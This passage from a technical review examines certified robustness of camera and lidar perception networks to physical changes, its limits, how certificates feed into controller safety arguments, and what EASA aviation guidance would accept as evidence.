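The formula for moving the camera assumes a flat surface with nothing in front of it. If the camera moves past a parked van, the van hides a different part of the sign at each position, and no homography describes that. If the camera only rotates about its own centre, however, the yaw formula holds for any scene.

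The translation results for traffic signs also warrant caution because, in the formulas that Durand and colleagues list, a sideways movement shears the picture. That is correct for a horizontal surface below the camera, such as a runway, but an upright sign facing the camera would slide across the frame without shearing.

Turning the camera also brings into view parts of the scene that the original photograph does not contain, so the software has to make up the missing pixels. For CIFAR-10 and a yaw of up to 2.5°, the certified share was 34% when the researchers filled the gaps with black and 42% when they mirrored the picture. For traffic signs, the share was zero with either method.

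### An uncertified case may still be safe

A zero in the table does not mean that the network fails on every sign. In the traffic-sign tests, VENUS ran out of time on 178 cases, and Durand and colleagues do not report the outcomes of the rest. A counterexample from the verifier would not prove a failure either, because the lines enclosing each pixel's curve leave some space around it, so the verifier may find a combination of pixel values that no camera angle produces.

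To show a real failure, an engineer has to find an angle at which the network gives a wrong answer on the actual transformed picture. This is easy to test with one parameter, because steps of 0.01° from 0 to 5° give only 501 pictures. One wrong answer among them demonstrates a failure. If all 501 answers are right, the network may still be wrong at angles between the steps, but the engineer has learned much more than the failed proof showed.

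A missing certificate does not prove that a network is vulnerable, so Durand and colleagues overstate their results when they describe them as revealing weaknesses to camera motion. Their conclusion is still plausible for the traffic-sign network, because in the 2026 competition α,β-CROWN found real counterexamples to most of the pixel-norm properties of networks from the same benchmark.

### Smoothing over camera positions

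Randomized smoothing can also certify robustness to physical changes. The software varies the camera's position at random, instead of adding noise to the pixels, and takes a vote over the resulting pictures. Suppose the positions are normally distributed along one axis with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, and the winning answer receives 99% of the vote. The formula for the smoothed classifier then gives a radius of 10 × 2.33, or about 23 centimetres. Because this radius is a physical distance, an engineer can compare it directly with the vibration of a camera mount.

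The difficulty is obtaining pictures from positions the camera never occupied. Hanjiang Hu and others began work on camera-motion smoothing in 2022, using dense point clouds of indoor scenes, from which software can project a picture for any position. Durand and colleagues point out that a later version, which adds the noise to the pixels, still needs a point cloud of the scene. A car on an unfamiliar road usually doesn't have one, though a warehouse robot might.

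The same group supplied a camera-motion benchmark to the verification competition, and α,β-CROWN proved 93 of its 100 cases in 2026. But the camera movements are tiny; Ladner and colleagues give a hundredth of a millimetre and 0.00025° as examples. The benchmark supplies only the lowest and highest value of each pixel, so the verifier can't use the fact that the pixel values change together as the camera moves.

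### Cameras combined with lidar

When a car ahead turns or brakes, both the camera image and the lidar data change. In *COMMIT* (2025), Huang, Chu and colleagues certify detectors against such changes. They placed a car in front of a simulated vehicle, turned the car by up to 30° either way or varied its distance between 10 and 15 metres, and recorded the resulting camera and lidar data. A certificate requires proof that the detector still finds the car with a confidence of at least 0.8, or that the detector's three-dimensional box keeps an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true one.

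They use median smoothing, with noise on both the pixel values and the positions of the lidar points. Since software can't try every angle, they divide the range into steps of 0.1° and calculate how far the sensor data can change between an arbitrary angle and the nearest grid angle. Let M_x be the largest such change in the image, M_p the largest in the lidar points, and σ_x and σ_p the noise levels. The confidence at any angle is then at least the lowest value, over all grid angles, of the percentile

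q = Φ(−√(M_x²/σ_x² + M_p²/σ_p²)).

With noise of 0.25 on both sensors and changes of 0.15 in the image and 0.20 in the lidar points, the square root is 1 and q is about 16%. If at least 84% of the noisy copies at every grid angle give a confidence of 0.8 or more, the smoothed detector finds the car at every angle in between as well.

This guarantee holds with 95% confidence and assumes that the sensor data change no more within each small step than they do between the ends of the step. Huang and colleagues checked this assumption by experiment but did not prove it.

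All five detectors they tested found the car in every unaltered scene. The table gives certified shares of the 62 rotation scenarios for four of them:

| Detector | Sensors | Confidence, up to 10° | IoU, up to 10° | Confidence, up to 30° | IoU, up to 30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 75.8% | 0% | 75.8% | 0% |
| SECOND | Lidar | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs | Both | 88.7% | 100% | 50.0% | 53.2% |
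| FocalsConv | Both | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that detectors with both sensors are more robust than those with one. CLOCs supports this, because it is the only detector in the table with substantial certified shares on both measures. When the car's distance varied from 10 to 15 metres, its certified shares were 61.3% for confidence and 48.4% for IoU. But FocalsConv, which also uses both sensors, has no certified boxes, so adding a sensor does not guarantee a better certificate.

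The FocalsConv results also show that a case can be uncertified whether or not testing finds a failure. Huang and colleagues tested the smoothed detectors at steps of 0.01°. For turns of up to 10°, no FocalsConv box had a certificate, but every box kept an IoU above 0.5 at every angle tested. No box had a certificate for turns of up to 15° either, and in that range every scenario contained an angle at which the box failed.

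These results come from 15 starting points in one simulated town, with variations in the car's colour and surroundings. They show that the method can handle large detectors, but they give little evidence of how often a detector on a real road would have a certificate.

### Covered regions and patches

For stickers and dirt, the perturbation set contains every image that differs from the original only inside one region of limited size, which can be anywhere and show anything. Researchers designed this set for printed patches that an attacker sticks on a sign, but it also covers a leaf, a splash of mud or a bird that fits inside the region.

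Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023) survey 17 certified defences of this kind in *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks*. Some have the network classify small parts of the picture separately and then take a vote. If a patch can touch 10 of the parts, it can switch 10 votes from the right answer to a rival, so the right answer needs a lead of more than 20. Because small parts contain little information, these defences classify only about 50% to 70% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly, while unprotected networks exceed 80%.

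A defence called PatchCleanser covers parts of the picture instead. It has a set of masks, chosen so that at least one of them hides the whole patch wherever the patch is, and it works in two rounds:

1. It classifies the picture once with each mask. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer.
2. If some answers disagree, it takes each dissenting masked picture and adds every mask in turn as a second cover. It trusts a dissenting answer only if all the second-round answers agree with it.

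An engineer can certify a labelled picture by checking that the network classifies it correctly under every pair of masks, which means 630 pairs for a set of 36 masks. Suppose an attacker then adds a patch. If the first mask hides the patch, the rest of the picture is clean, so the network is right with any second mask. If the first mask leaves part of the patch visible and the network gives a wrong answer, one of the second masks will hide the patch and restore the right answer. PatchCleanser then rejects the wrong answer because the second masks don't all reproduce it.

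Masking lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures by only about one percentage point, and it works with almost any classifier. But it is slow, because the network has to run on dozens of masked copies of each picture. According to Xiang and colleagues, the best defences need 10 to 100 times as much computation as an unprotected network, which may be too much for a moving car.

Most of the defences also allow for only one patch, covering about 2% of the picture. If a stop sign 75 centimetres wide fills the picture, the patch is a square about 11 centimetres wide. That is large enough for a sticker or a leaf but far too small for the parked ambulance that hid part of the sign in the tests by Vassilev and colleagues.

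Few of the defences in the survey go beyond classification. ObjectSeeker uses masks to stop a patch from hiding an object from a detector, even when the patch's size and shape are not known in advance. Work on patches has continued since the survey, for example in *Robustness Verification against Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (2026).

### Images from a generator

Some changes have no convenient formula, so researchers train a second network to produce them. This generator turns a few numbers into a picture, and the verifier treats the generator and the classifier as one long network. The perturbation set is then a small range of the generator's input numbers.

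The verification competition includes three benchmarks of this kind. In one, a generator slants handwritten digits by various amounts, and the verifier must prove that a classifier still classifies them correctly. Six verifiers settled all 72 cases in 2026, with 64 proofs and 8 counterexamples. In another, a generator draws the road with a vehicle at a chosen distance ahead, and a second network uses the picture to estimate that distance. The two best verifiers proved 8 of the 21 cases and refuted 12.

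The third benchmark involves an aircraft taxiing along a centre line. A generator produces the camera image from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers that represent the surroundings, and a controller uses that image to steer. The verifier must show that the steering stays close to a simple linear formula, and α,β-CROWN proved 59 of the 60 cases. The generator and controller together form a network with only four inputs, which makes verification far easier than it would be with thousands of separate pixels.

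A proof of this kind covers only pictures that the generator can draw. If the generator's training data contained no wet taxiways, the certificate probably does not cover them, even if the aircraft taxis in the rain every day. In the distance benchmark, the verifier checks only whether the two networks agree, so a counterexample may come from a bad picture rather than a bad estimate.

In *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026) use a generator that needs no training, because they derive its constants from the camera's focal length, its resolution and the known shape of a flat target, such as a stop sign or a runway marking. They use this generator to train a network that estimates the camera's position and angle from a picture, with a proven limit on the error.

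The guarantee holds only if the picture is purely black and white and the whole target is visible. Camera positions that are far apart must also produce different pictures, because otherwise no network could tell the positions apart. The real picture may differ from the generated one only by a limited amount of pixel noise. Santa Cruz and colleagues tested the network on a traffic sign, using a camera that records changes in brightness, and the network's estimates stayed within the proven limit.

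### Natural changes with and without a certificate

Researchers can now certify several of the natural changes that pixel balls leave out, each under its own conditions:

| Natural change | What the proof requires |
|---|---|
| Exposure, contrast, fog at one distance | The same formula at every pixel |
| Camera rotation | A known lens and a rule for the missing edges |
| Camera movement | A flat, unobstructed surface or a point cloud |
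| Another car turning or changing distance | Simulated data for every sensor |
| A sticker, leaf or patch of dirt | A limit on the covered area, usually for one region |
| Changes drawn by a generator | A generator that reproduces the real change |

Rain, snow and glare have no generally accepted formula. Graphics programs have settings for them, but two programs can produce quite different results. A certificate for the fog filter that Lambertenghi and colleagues used would not have covered the fog in their graphics engine, and a certificate for either might not cover real fog.

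Novel objects pose a more basic problem than the lack of a formula. An engineer can vary a camera's angle from 0° to 5°, but there is no similar parameter that changes the objects in the training data into every object that might fall off a lorry. If none of the network's labels fits the object, the engineer also can't specify which output the proof should preserve.

Most of these methods adapt techniques from pixel balls, as Mangal and colleagues said was possible. VENUS and α,β-CROWN still produce the proofs once the pixel limits are set, and COMMIT uses the mathematics of randomized smoothing. The methods also share the weaknesses of pixel-norm proofs. Each proof starts from one picture or scene, the verified networks are mostly small, and smoothing needs many runs for each answer. Verifier bugs are another shared weakness. On the slanted-digit benchmark, Ladner and colleagues recorded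 seven wrong results or missing counterexamples for the verifier ACT.

Pixel balls are still needed even when an engineer has a good formula for the physical change. A certificate for yaw covers images that software calculated from one photograph. If a real camera turns by 2°, its image also contains new sensor noise, so it will almost never match the calculated one exactly. The certified set must therefore include a small pixel ball around every calculated image to cover the real one. Santa Cruz and colleagues do this for black-and-white images by including a noise limit.

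## From a stable perception output to a safe vehicle

A certificate guarantees that a network's output stays the same, or nearly the same, when the image changes slightly. Whether the vehicle hits something depends on what the controller does with that output. To use a certificate to argue that the vehicle is safe, an engineer also has to show that the output is close enough to the truth, that the controller tolerates the remaining error, and that both hold on every frame along the route.

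### An error limit that a controller can use

Suppose a network estimates how far an aircraft is from the centre line of a taxiway. Let z(x) be its estimate on image x and y the true offset. If a disturbance δ changes the image, then

|z(x + δ) − y| ≤ |z(x + δ) − z(x)| + |z(x) − y|.

A certificate can limit the first term on the right, which is how far a disturbance of bounded size can move the estimate, but not the second, which is the error on the undisturbed image. If the certificate limits the first term to 0.5 metres and the engineer can justify a limit of 1 metre on the second, the total error is at most 1.5 metres.

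Now take a simplified controller that removes 20% of the estimated offset at each step, while wind pushes the aircraft sideways by up to 0.1 metres. After one step, the offset is at most

0.8·|y| + 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.1 = 0.8·|y| + 0.4.

An aircraft that starts within 2 metres of the line is still within 0.8 × 2 + 0.4 = 2 metres of it after one step, and the same holds after every later step. If the taxiway extends 8 metres to each side, the aircraft never leaves it.

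The proof does not hold if the error exceeds its limit on some frames. With this controller, one estimate that is wrong by 20 metres in the worst direction can increase the aircraft's offset from 2 to 5.7 metres, but the aircraft recovers if the next estimates are good. A second such error in a row can increase the offset to 8.7 metres, which puts the aircraft off the taxiway.

Control engineers can design controllers that tolerate perception errors. *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control* (2019) searches for simulated runs that fail, uses them to build a simple model of the perception errors, and then designs lane-keeping and braking controllers that stay safe under that model. Santa Cruz and colleagues observe that methods for safe control usually assume a limit on the perception error instead of deriving one. They prove a limit on the total error, but only for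 a flat target of known shape. For most other networks, the limit on the second term has to come from testing.

### Safe sets of labels

Requiring a classifier's label to stay the same can be stricter than the controller needs. *Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) allows the label to change as long as the new one leads to equally safe or more cautious driving.

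In the case study, a network classifies the weather or the road surface from a camera frame. Software converts the label into a range for the cornering stiffness, which measures how much sideways force the tyres produce for a given slip angle. The controller uses this range to set the steering and a maximum speed. Overestimating the stiffness lets the car go too fast for the road, while underestimating it only slows the car down.

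| Weather | Cornering stiffness (newtons per radian) | Safe labels |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 80,000–120,000 | All four |
| Light rain | 60,000–80,000 | Light rain, heavy rain, snow |
| Heavy rain | 40,000–60,000 | Heavy rain, snow |
| Snow | 20,000–40,000 | Snow |

The proof uses randomized smoothing. Let p_a be the share of noisy copies that receive the winning label, and p_b the share that receive the most common label outside its safe set. The answer stays inside the safe set for any change with an L2 size of up to

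τ = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_a) − Φ⁻¹(p_b)).

An ordinary certificate sets p_b to the runner-up's probability, whether or not confusing the two labels is dangerous. Suppose σ is 0.5 and 60% of the copies receive "heavy rain", 38% "snow" and 2% "light rain". The ordinary radius is 0.14, with p_b taken from snow, while the safe-set radius is 0.58, with p_b taken from light rain, the only answer that counts as dangerous.

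The safe set in this formula depends on the label the network gives the unaltered image. If the road is snowy but the network labels the unaltered image "sunny", all four labels count as safe and the certificate excludes none of them. Yang and colleagues therefore assume that the prediction on the unaltered image is correct.

The label proof also does not guarantee what the control proof requires, which is that the stiffness range contains the true value. If an attacker turns a heavy-rain frame into "snow", the label is safe, but the controller receives a range of 20,000–40,000 when the true value is between 40,000 and 60,000. One repair is to extend every range upwards to 120,000, since the true weather could be any condition better than the label indicates. The controller would then have to handle a wider range, which could reduce its performance.

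### The vehicle case study

Yang and colleagues tested the method on frames from the CARLA driving simulator and on two collections of real road images, RTK and RobotCar. They measured how unstable the steering became when an attacker tried to make the car drive too fast. On this measure, which has no stated unit, zero means the car stays near the lane centre.

| Images | Task | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack | Instability under attack, ordinary network | Lowest instability under attack, smoothed network |
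|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | Weather | 98.6% | 0% | 200 | 6.36 |
| RTK | Road surface | 94.2% | 80% | 37.5 | 18.99 |
| RobotCar | Weather | 95.6% | 69% | 61.5 | 6.82 |

Without an attack, the ordinary network's instability was zero on CARLA, RobotCar and RTK. Smoothing removed most of the instability that the attack caused on CARLA and RobotCar, and about half of it on RTK.

The paper gives the attack size as 255 without naming a norm or a scale. If it is an L2 distance in grey levels, it equals 1 on the 0-to-1 scale, within the paper's range of certified radii (0.55 to 2.26). The remaining instability must come from frames without a large enough certified radius or from frames that the smoothed network misjudges even without an attack.

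In a second version, a network estimates the stiffness directly and the software applies median smoothing. Instability under attack was zero on all three collections, compared with 200 for the same kind of network without smoothing. However, the maximum safe speed was lower, at about 16 in the paper's units even without an attack, compared with 28 to 29 for the version with labels.

With this version, a moving car, which has only the altered frame, can also combine the two error terms. Suppose the attack is as large as the noise level σ, and the 16th and 84th percentiles of the estimates on noisy copies of the altered frame are 45,000 and 65,000. The median for the original frame must then lie between these values. If that median is always within 5,000 of the true stiffness on unaltered frames, the true stiffness is between 40,000 and 70,000. The published theorem takes the percentiles from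 the original image, so a car would need this adjusted form.

The case study simplifies driving in several ways. It models the car as a bicycle, with one front and one rear wheel. The camera network supplies only the road grip, so the controller gets error-free lane position and heading from elsewhere. The stiffness range for each label is assumed, and the range for dry asphalt differs between tasks. The final guarantee concerns staying near the lane centre, and the model includes no obstacles.

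### Robustness checks in a probabilistic model

When no useful error limit holds on every frame, an engineer can calculate the probability of an accident instead. Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2022), in *Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components*, present a method, DeepDECS, that includes local robustness in this calculation:

1. Run one or more checks on every labelled test input, and group the inputs by result. One check asks whether the network is locally robust at that input, and another whether its confidence is at least 0.8.
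2. In each group, count how often the network mistakes each class for another.
3. Put these frequencies into a Markov chain, a model in which the system moves between states with fixed probabilities.
4. Search for controller settings that meet the safety requirement, such as a 75% chance of finishing a journey without a collision.

In operation, the software runs the same checks on each new input, and the controller can be more cautious when a check fails.

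Their first example is a simulated robot that decides at each waypoint whether to go on or wait for another moving object to pass. The robustness check uses an L2 radius of 0.05. These are the shares of correct predictions:

| Inputs | Robot on a collision course | Robot on a clear course |
|---|---|---|
| All | 91% | 78% |
| Locally robust | 94% | 90% |
| Not shown to be robust | 83% | About 50% |

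This is the correlation between robustness and accuracy that Mangal and colleagues cite. It is strong here, especially on clear courses, where a prediction without a certificate is correct no more than half the time.

To measure the benefit for the whole system, Calinescu and colleagues compared the best available controllers with the best possible for a robot with perfect perception. Each controller has a collision risk and a travel time, so the best ones form a trade-off curve. The table gives the average distance from the perfect-perception curve, where smaller is better. In the second example, a system that alerts an inattentive driver, the trade-off is between risk and nuisance.

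| Checks used | Robot | Driver alerts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 300 |
| Local robustness | 0.13 | 78 |
| Confidence | 0.14 | 48 |
| Both | 0.11 | 41 |

The robustness check reduced both systems' distance from perfect perception. But these distances mix quantities such as probability and time, so a fall from 0.20 to 0.13 does not mean 35% fewer collisions.

The confidence check did almost as well for the robot and better for the driver alerts. In the journal version, *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (2024), the check takes as little as 0.2 milliseconds per prediction, compared with up to 110 milliseconds for both checks together.

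The model uses robustness only as a sign that a prediction is probably right. The calculation doesn't use the guarantee against disturbances, so any other signal that separates right answers from wrong ones would work as well. Calinescu and colleagues prove that adding a poor check never makes the best available controller worse, because the controller can ignore a random check and reverse one that is always wrong.

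The robot's network also takes five numbers as input instead of an image. The numbers describe the other object's relative position and movement. For the position values, a radius of 0.05 corresponds to about half a unit of distance, which is the robot's own radius, so the ball has a clear physical meaning. A ball in pixel space has no such direct meaning, and the correlation could be weaker there.

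### A taxiing system with a camera

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, applied a similar model to a real camera network. TaxiNet, part of an experimental Boeing system, estimates an aircraft's distance from the taxiway centre line and its heading. The researchers sorted the estimates into five classes of position and three of heading, and measured the errors on 11,108 images. They then used a program to calculate the probability that the aircraft strays more than 8 metres from the line or turns more than 35° away from it.

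One study of TaxiNet could not use an off-the-shelf robustness check, partly because the network outputs continuous values and its training data was unavailable. The study instead extracted rules that link patterns inside the network to large errors. If an image matches one of these rules, the system takes another. About 82% of the images passed this check. On those images, accuracy was 65.8% for position and 76.0% for heading, compared with 62.4% and 70.0% on all images.

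These modest gains had a larger effect on the system. If an aircraft starts on the line pointing straight ahead, the probabilities in the published tables imply that its chance of breaking the heading limit within two control steps is about 0.98% without the rules and 0.43% with them. Both figures describe a coarse model, not a real aircraft, but they show how better perception can make a system safer.

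Mangal and colleagues rely on both studies when they suggest that robustness can make a whole system safer, but neither study tests the whole argument on images. The evidence that robust predictions are more accurate comes from networks whose inputs are short lists of measurements, and the camera study did not measure robustness.

TaxiNet's errors also depend on where earlier errors have taken the aircraft. The network places the aircraft in the right position class on 84% of images taken near the centre line, but on only 25% of those taken farthest to one side and 36% of those taken farthest to the other. An aircraft that has drifted therefore gets worse estimates when it most needs good ones. Păsăreanu and colleagues attribute this to training mainly on runs that follow the line. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception (2021)* describes the general feedback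 loop, in which position and surroundings determine the image, the image determines the estimate, and the controller's response determines the next position.

### Errors that last for several frames

Vehicles rarely act on one frame, so a single miss may do no harm. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian on 1% of frames and the car can tolerate up to nine misses in a row. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing ten given frames in a row is 10⁻²⁰. If they are fully correlated, so that the detector misses either all ten frames or none, the probability is 1%. Certifying each image separately does not establish how correlated the misses are.

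Real errors probably lie between these extremes, but even partial correlation can make long runs of misses far more likely. Suppose low sun affects 2% of encounters, and the detector misses half of all frames in those encounters and none in the rest. The average miss rate is still 1%. Even if misses within an encounter are independent, the probability of ten in a row is 0.02 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 50,000. That is roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ times the probability if all misses were independent.

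In the real drive that Vassilev and colleagues recorded, the detectors' confidence in a stop sign collapsed and took about 3 metres of travel to recover, as happens when errors in successive frames are correlated. Errors can also be correlated across cameras. Three networks that each fail on 1% of frames would all fail together on one frame in a million if their errors were independent, but low sun can blind all three cameras at once.

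The taxiing model assumes that each new picture passes or fails the check independently of the earlier ones. Each picture has a 17.9% chance of failing, and the system gives up after ten failures in a row, so the modeled probability of giving up is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. But ten pictures taken within moments of each other, in the same light and from the same spot, could easily all fail for the same reason.

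Local robustness can make errors more persistent. While a car waits at a junction, successive frames may differ only by sensor noise. If that noise stays within a certified ball, the network gives the same answer on every frame. If that answer is wrong, voting over several frames doesn't correct it. An uncertified network might change its answer from frame to frame, which would alert the software to a problem.

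Recent work models persistent conditions more directly. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) divides the TaxiNet images into bright and dark sets and analyses a run in each condition separately. It compares this with a pooled model that resamples the lighting at every step. The separate analyses capture errors that last as long as the lighting does, although errors within each run may have other shared causes.

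Two other methods deal with uncertain or changing error rates. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) uses conformal prediction, which replaces a single estimate with a set that has a stated probability of containing the true value. A shield can then block actions that would be unsafe for at least one member of the set. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) extends DeepDECS with a monitor that detects when inputs no longer resemble the test data, then repairs the network and updates the controller. All three methods estimate errors from labelled data and do not need pixel-norm certificates.

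### Equal failures with unequal harm

Certified accuracy counts every uncertified image equally, although the consequences of a changed answer vary widely. A car travelling at 50 km/h on dry asphalt needs about 27 metres to stop, by the formula that Vassilev and colleagues use with a reaction time of one second. The distance left over determines how long the detector can miss a stationary object before a collision becomes unavoidable. At 30 frames a second, the limits are:

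| Object | Distance left over | Frames the detector can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian 30 metres ahead | 2.8 metres | 6 |
| Parked car 100 metres ahead | 73 metres | 157 |

Losing the pedestrian or the parked car for ten frames would count as the same failure in a robustness test. On the road, the vehicle would hit the pedestrian, but it would still have almost five seconds before it had to brake for the parked car.

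With speed signs, the direction of the error matters. If a network reads a 30 km/h sign as 50, the car's stopping distance doubles from about 13 to 27 metres. If it reads 50 as 30, the car slows down. An engineer could therefore include a reading of 30 in the safe set for a 50 sign, but exclude a reading of 50 from the safe set for a 30 sign. But slowing down can also be dangerous, because a car that suddenly brakes from 120 to 30 km/h on a motorway may be hit from behind. A safe set must therefore depend on the traffic and the car's current speed as well as the sign.

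Engineers could also report certified accuracy separately for each kind of hazard, such as pedestrians within 30 metres, which would be more relevant to safety. Near objects also cover more pixels, so a perturbation within the certified L2 ball is less likely to erase them from the image.

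## What aviation and road-vehicle standards would accept a certificate as evidence for

Engineers who want to use a certificate in a safety case must convince an authority that it is relevant evidence. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) *Concept Paper*, Issue 02 (2024), lists objectives for machine learning in systems that assist people or share tasks with them. The paper is not binding, but EASA is basing new rules on it, according to the terms of reference for that work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*.

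### Stability and robustness in EASA's sense

EASA distinguishes between stability and robustness, two properties that researchers often group together as robustness. Stability means that small fluctuations in the input, such as "noise on sensors", hardly change the output. Robustness means that the network keeps performing in adverse conditions, such as "weather conditions like snow, fog for computer vision".

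Objective IMP-09 requires applicants to verify the stability of the network that will run on the aircraft, and IMP-10 requires them to verify its robustness. LM-12 and LM-13 require the same checks on the trained network, before engineers convert it for the aircraft's computer.

EASA defines the stability of a network with a formula:

‖x′ − x‖ < δ ⇒ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε.

Here δ limits the change to the input (the radius, which researchers usually call ε), and EASA's ε limits the resulting change to the output. A certificate for the coordinates of a runway bounding box proves that such a limit holds for every input within δ of one image. A classifier's certificate also fits the formula if any change of label counts as larger than ε. What researchers call a robustness certificate is therefore evidence of what EASA calls stability, but it does not show how well the system performs in fog.

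| Objective | What applicants must verify | What a pixel-norm certificate can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| LM-11 | Stability of the training process when the data or the random starting weights change | Nothing by itself, since it covers one trained network |
| LM-12, IMP-09 | Stability of the network under input fluctuations | Direct evidence around each certified image |
| LM-13 | Robustness of the trained network, including unfamiliar and adversarial inputs | Evidence for the adversarial cases only |
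| IMP-10 | Robustness of the deployed network in adverse conditions and on unfamiliar inputs | Almost nothing |
| IMP-06 | That conversion for the aircraft's computer preserved the network's properties | Evidence for one such property, if engineers certify the converted network |

If a system is approved for bad weather such as fog, sensor noise must not change its answer in those conditions either. Engineers can check this by certifying small pixel-norm balls around foggy images. Sun and colleagues found that certified radii tend to shrink in fog, so this may be harder to show than in clear weather.

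Under LM-13, EASA calls formal methods (mathematical proof techniques) promising but "limited to local evaluations" in the current state of research. In the use it describes in most detail, a solver searches for adversarial inputs and engineers retrain the network on them. A certificate would instead prove that the ball contains no adversarial inputs.

None of the stability objectives requires a proof. EASA asks for "verification cases", which engineers can supply by running the network on noisy copies of test images. For random noise, such tests can be more informative than a worst-case proof, so a certificate adds most when an applicant must also consider deliberate attacks.

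Under IMP-06, by contrast, EASA expects specific verification methods, such as formal ones, to be necessary. Suppose engineers convert a network to 8-bit integers and prove that no score changes by more than 0.01 anywhere in each certified ball. The margin between two classes can then fall by at most 0.02, so every certificate with a proven margin above 0.02 throughout its ball also holds for the converted network. Comparing the two networks on test images would not be enough, because it leaves the rest of each ball unchecked.

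### Coverage of the whole operational design domain

LM-12 and IMP-09 require stability throughout the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions under which a system is declared fit to operate. The ODD includes edge cases, where one condition has a rare value, and corner cases, where at least two do. LM-16 also requires applicants to confirm that their stability checks of the trained network covered the whole ODD.

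Certificates at sampled images do not cover the operational design domain (ODD), because almost all new camera images fall outside the certified balls. Engineers also define an ODD by quantities such as distance to the runway, height of the sun and visibility, whereas a ball is a range of pixel values around one image. Certifying balls around a thousand images taken at a visibility of 3 kilometres therefore does not prove robustness for every image at that visibility.

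EASA's formula also cannot hold for a useful classifier on every possible image. Someone could turn a picture of a stop sign into a picture of a speed-limit sign through a series of changes, each smaller than δ, and a classifier that tells the two signs apart must change its label at some step. The classifier can therefore be stable only on images that are far enough from the boundary between two labels, and the engineer would have to show that every image in the ODD is that far away.

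A network that outputs positions can satisfy the formula everywhere if it has a Lipschitz constant K, but an accurate network can't have a very small K. Suppose a runway of 100 by 20 pixels differs from the surrounding grass by 0.3 in each of the three colour channels. Moving it 100 pixels sideways changes 12,000 values, an L2 distance of 0.3 × √12,000, or about 33. Each corner's correct position also moves 100 pixels, so an accurate network needs a K of at least 100/33, or about 3 pixels per unit of L2 distance.

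Sensor noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 has an L2 size of 3.9 on an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Under this noise, the tightest possible guarantee for any such network is that a predicted corner moves by at most about 12 pixels. That guarantee covers the whole operational design domain (ODD), but it is probably too loose for landing.

By contrast, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, studied networks with few inputs that replace large tables of collision-avoidance advice. They ran each network on every entry in the table and stored the entries it got wrong in a smaller table, which the software consults first. In the best designs, the networks reproduced at least 97% of the entries, and the combined system gives the right advice for every entry in the original table.

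This check covers only the grid points in the table. In an earlier version, other researchers also covered the space between them. They divided a reduced set of inputs into 304,000 boxes and used verifiers to check the network's advice in each one. Camera networks have far too many possible inputs for either method. They also lack a table of correct answers, so even with unlimited computing power, the software could not determine which images to correct.

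For cameras, sampling by condition is more realistic. EASA asks applicants to evaluate a network's performance for all pairs of ODD parameters. With six parameters, each divided into five bands, there are 15,625 full combinations but only 375 pairs of bands. Engineers could organise stability evidence by these pairs. If they certified 300 independent images from one pair of bands without a failure, they could be 95% confident that at least 99% of images from those conditions can be certified.

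This would still be a statistical estimate, and EASA has not said whether it would count as coverage. Most current image networks also could not achieve this. At a certified accuracy of 66%, the chance of certifying ten random images in a row is under 2%.

### What ForMuLA and MLEAP found

EASA has supported two projects on how formal methods could meet its objectives. In ForMuLA (2023), EASA and Collins Aerospace studied a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. They used formal methods and supporting statistics to assess data quality and to check the network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour.

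The EASA and Collins project gives concrete evidence that proofs can contribute to several certification objectives. But its network doesn't process camera images, and the output goes to maintenance staff on the ground. EASA and Collins concluded that the tools needed further development to handle larger problems, and called for more research on networks with many inputs.

MLEAP continued this work with Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the company Numalis. In 2024, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, in *MLEAP*, summarised its results, which are the consortium's opinion and not EASA's. These are some of their ratings:

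| Purpose | Statistical tests | Formal methods |
|---|---|---|
| Stability of the training process | Suitable | Not suitable |
| Stability of the trained or deployed network | Suitable | Suitable |
| Robustness in corner cases | Suitable | Possible in combination with statistics |
| Use at large scale | Possible through sampling | Possible, but only locally |

The ratings support using certificates for stability, but statistical tests are rated equally well for stability and better for corner cases. Galibert and colleagues found that most properties that tools can verify are local, except where a network has few enough inputs for a proof over the whole input space. They don't think this prevents meaningful validation, and they recommend combining methods.

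The project included one vision task, detecting dents and lightning damage on aircraft, but the ratings apply to networks in general. For images, Galibert and colleagues distinguish changes at the pixel, domain, object, scene and scenario levels. A pixel-norm certificate deals only with the pixel level.

### Aviation rules in late 2026

EASA published its first formal proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. EASA says it sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), a second proposal was due in 2026. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (September 2026) described the agency as still moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation.

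That month, EASA (2026) presented its approach to aviation authorities from Asia and the Pacific. Its paper lists the first proposal among recent work but does not list a second. EASA suggests in the paper that authorities ask whether an applicant's validation evidence covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions". A certificate for a clear-weather image could provide only a small part of that evidence.

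EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the *Concept Paper* for comment until 12 August. It extends the guidance to more automated systems and other kinds of AI, such as reinforcement learning. EASA's *More information on the concept paper consultation* still listed it as a proposal in early December.

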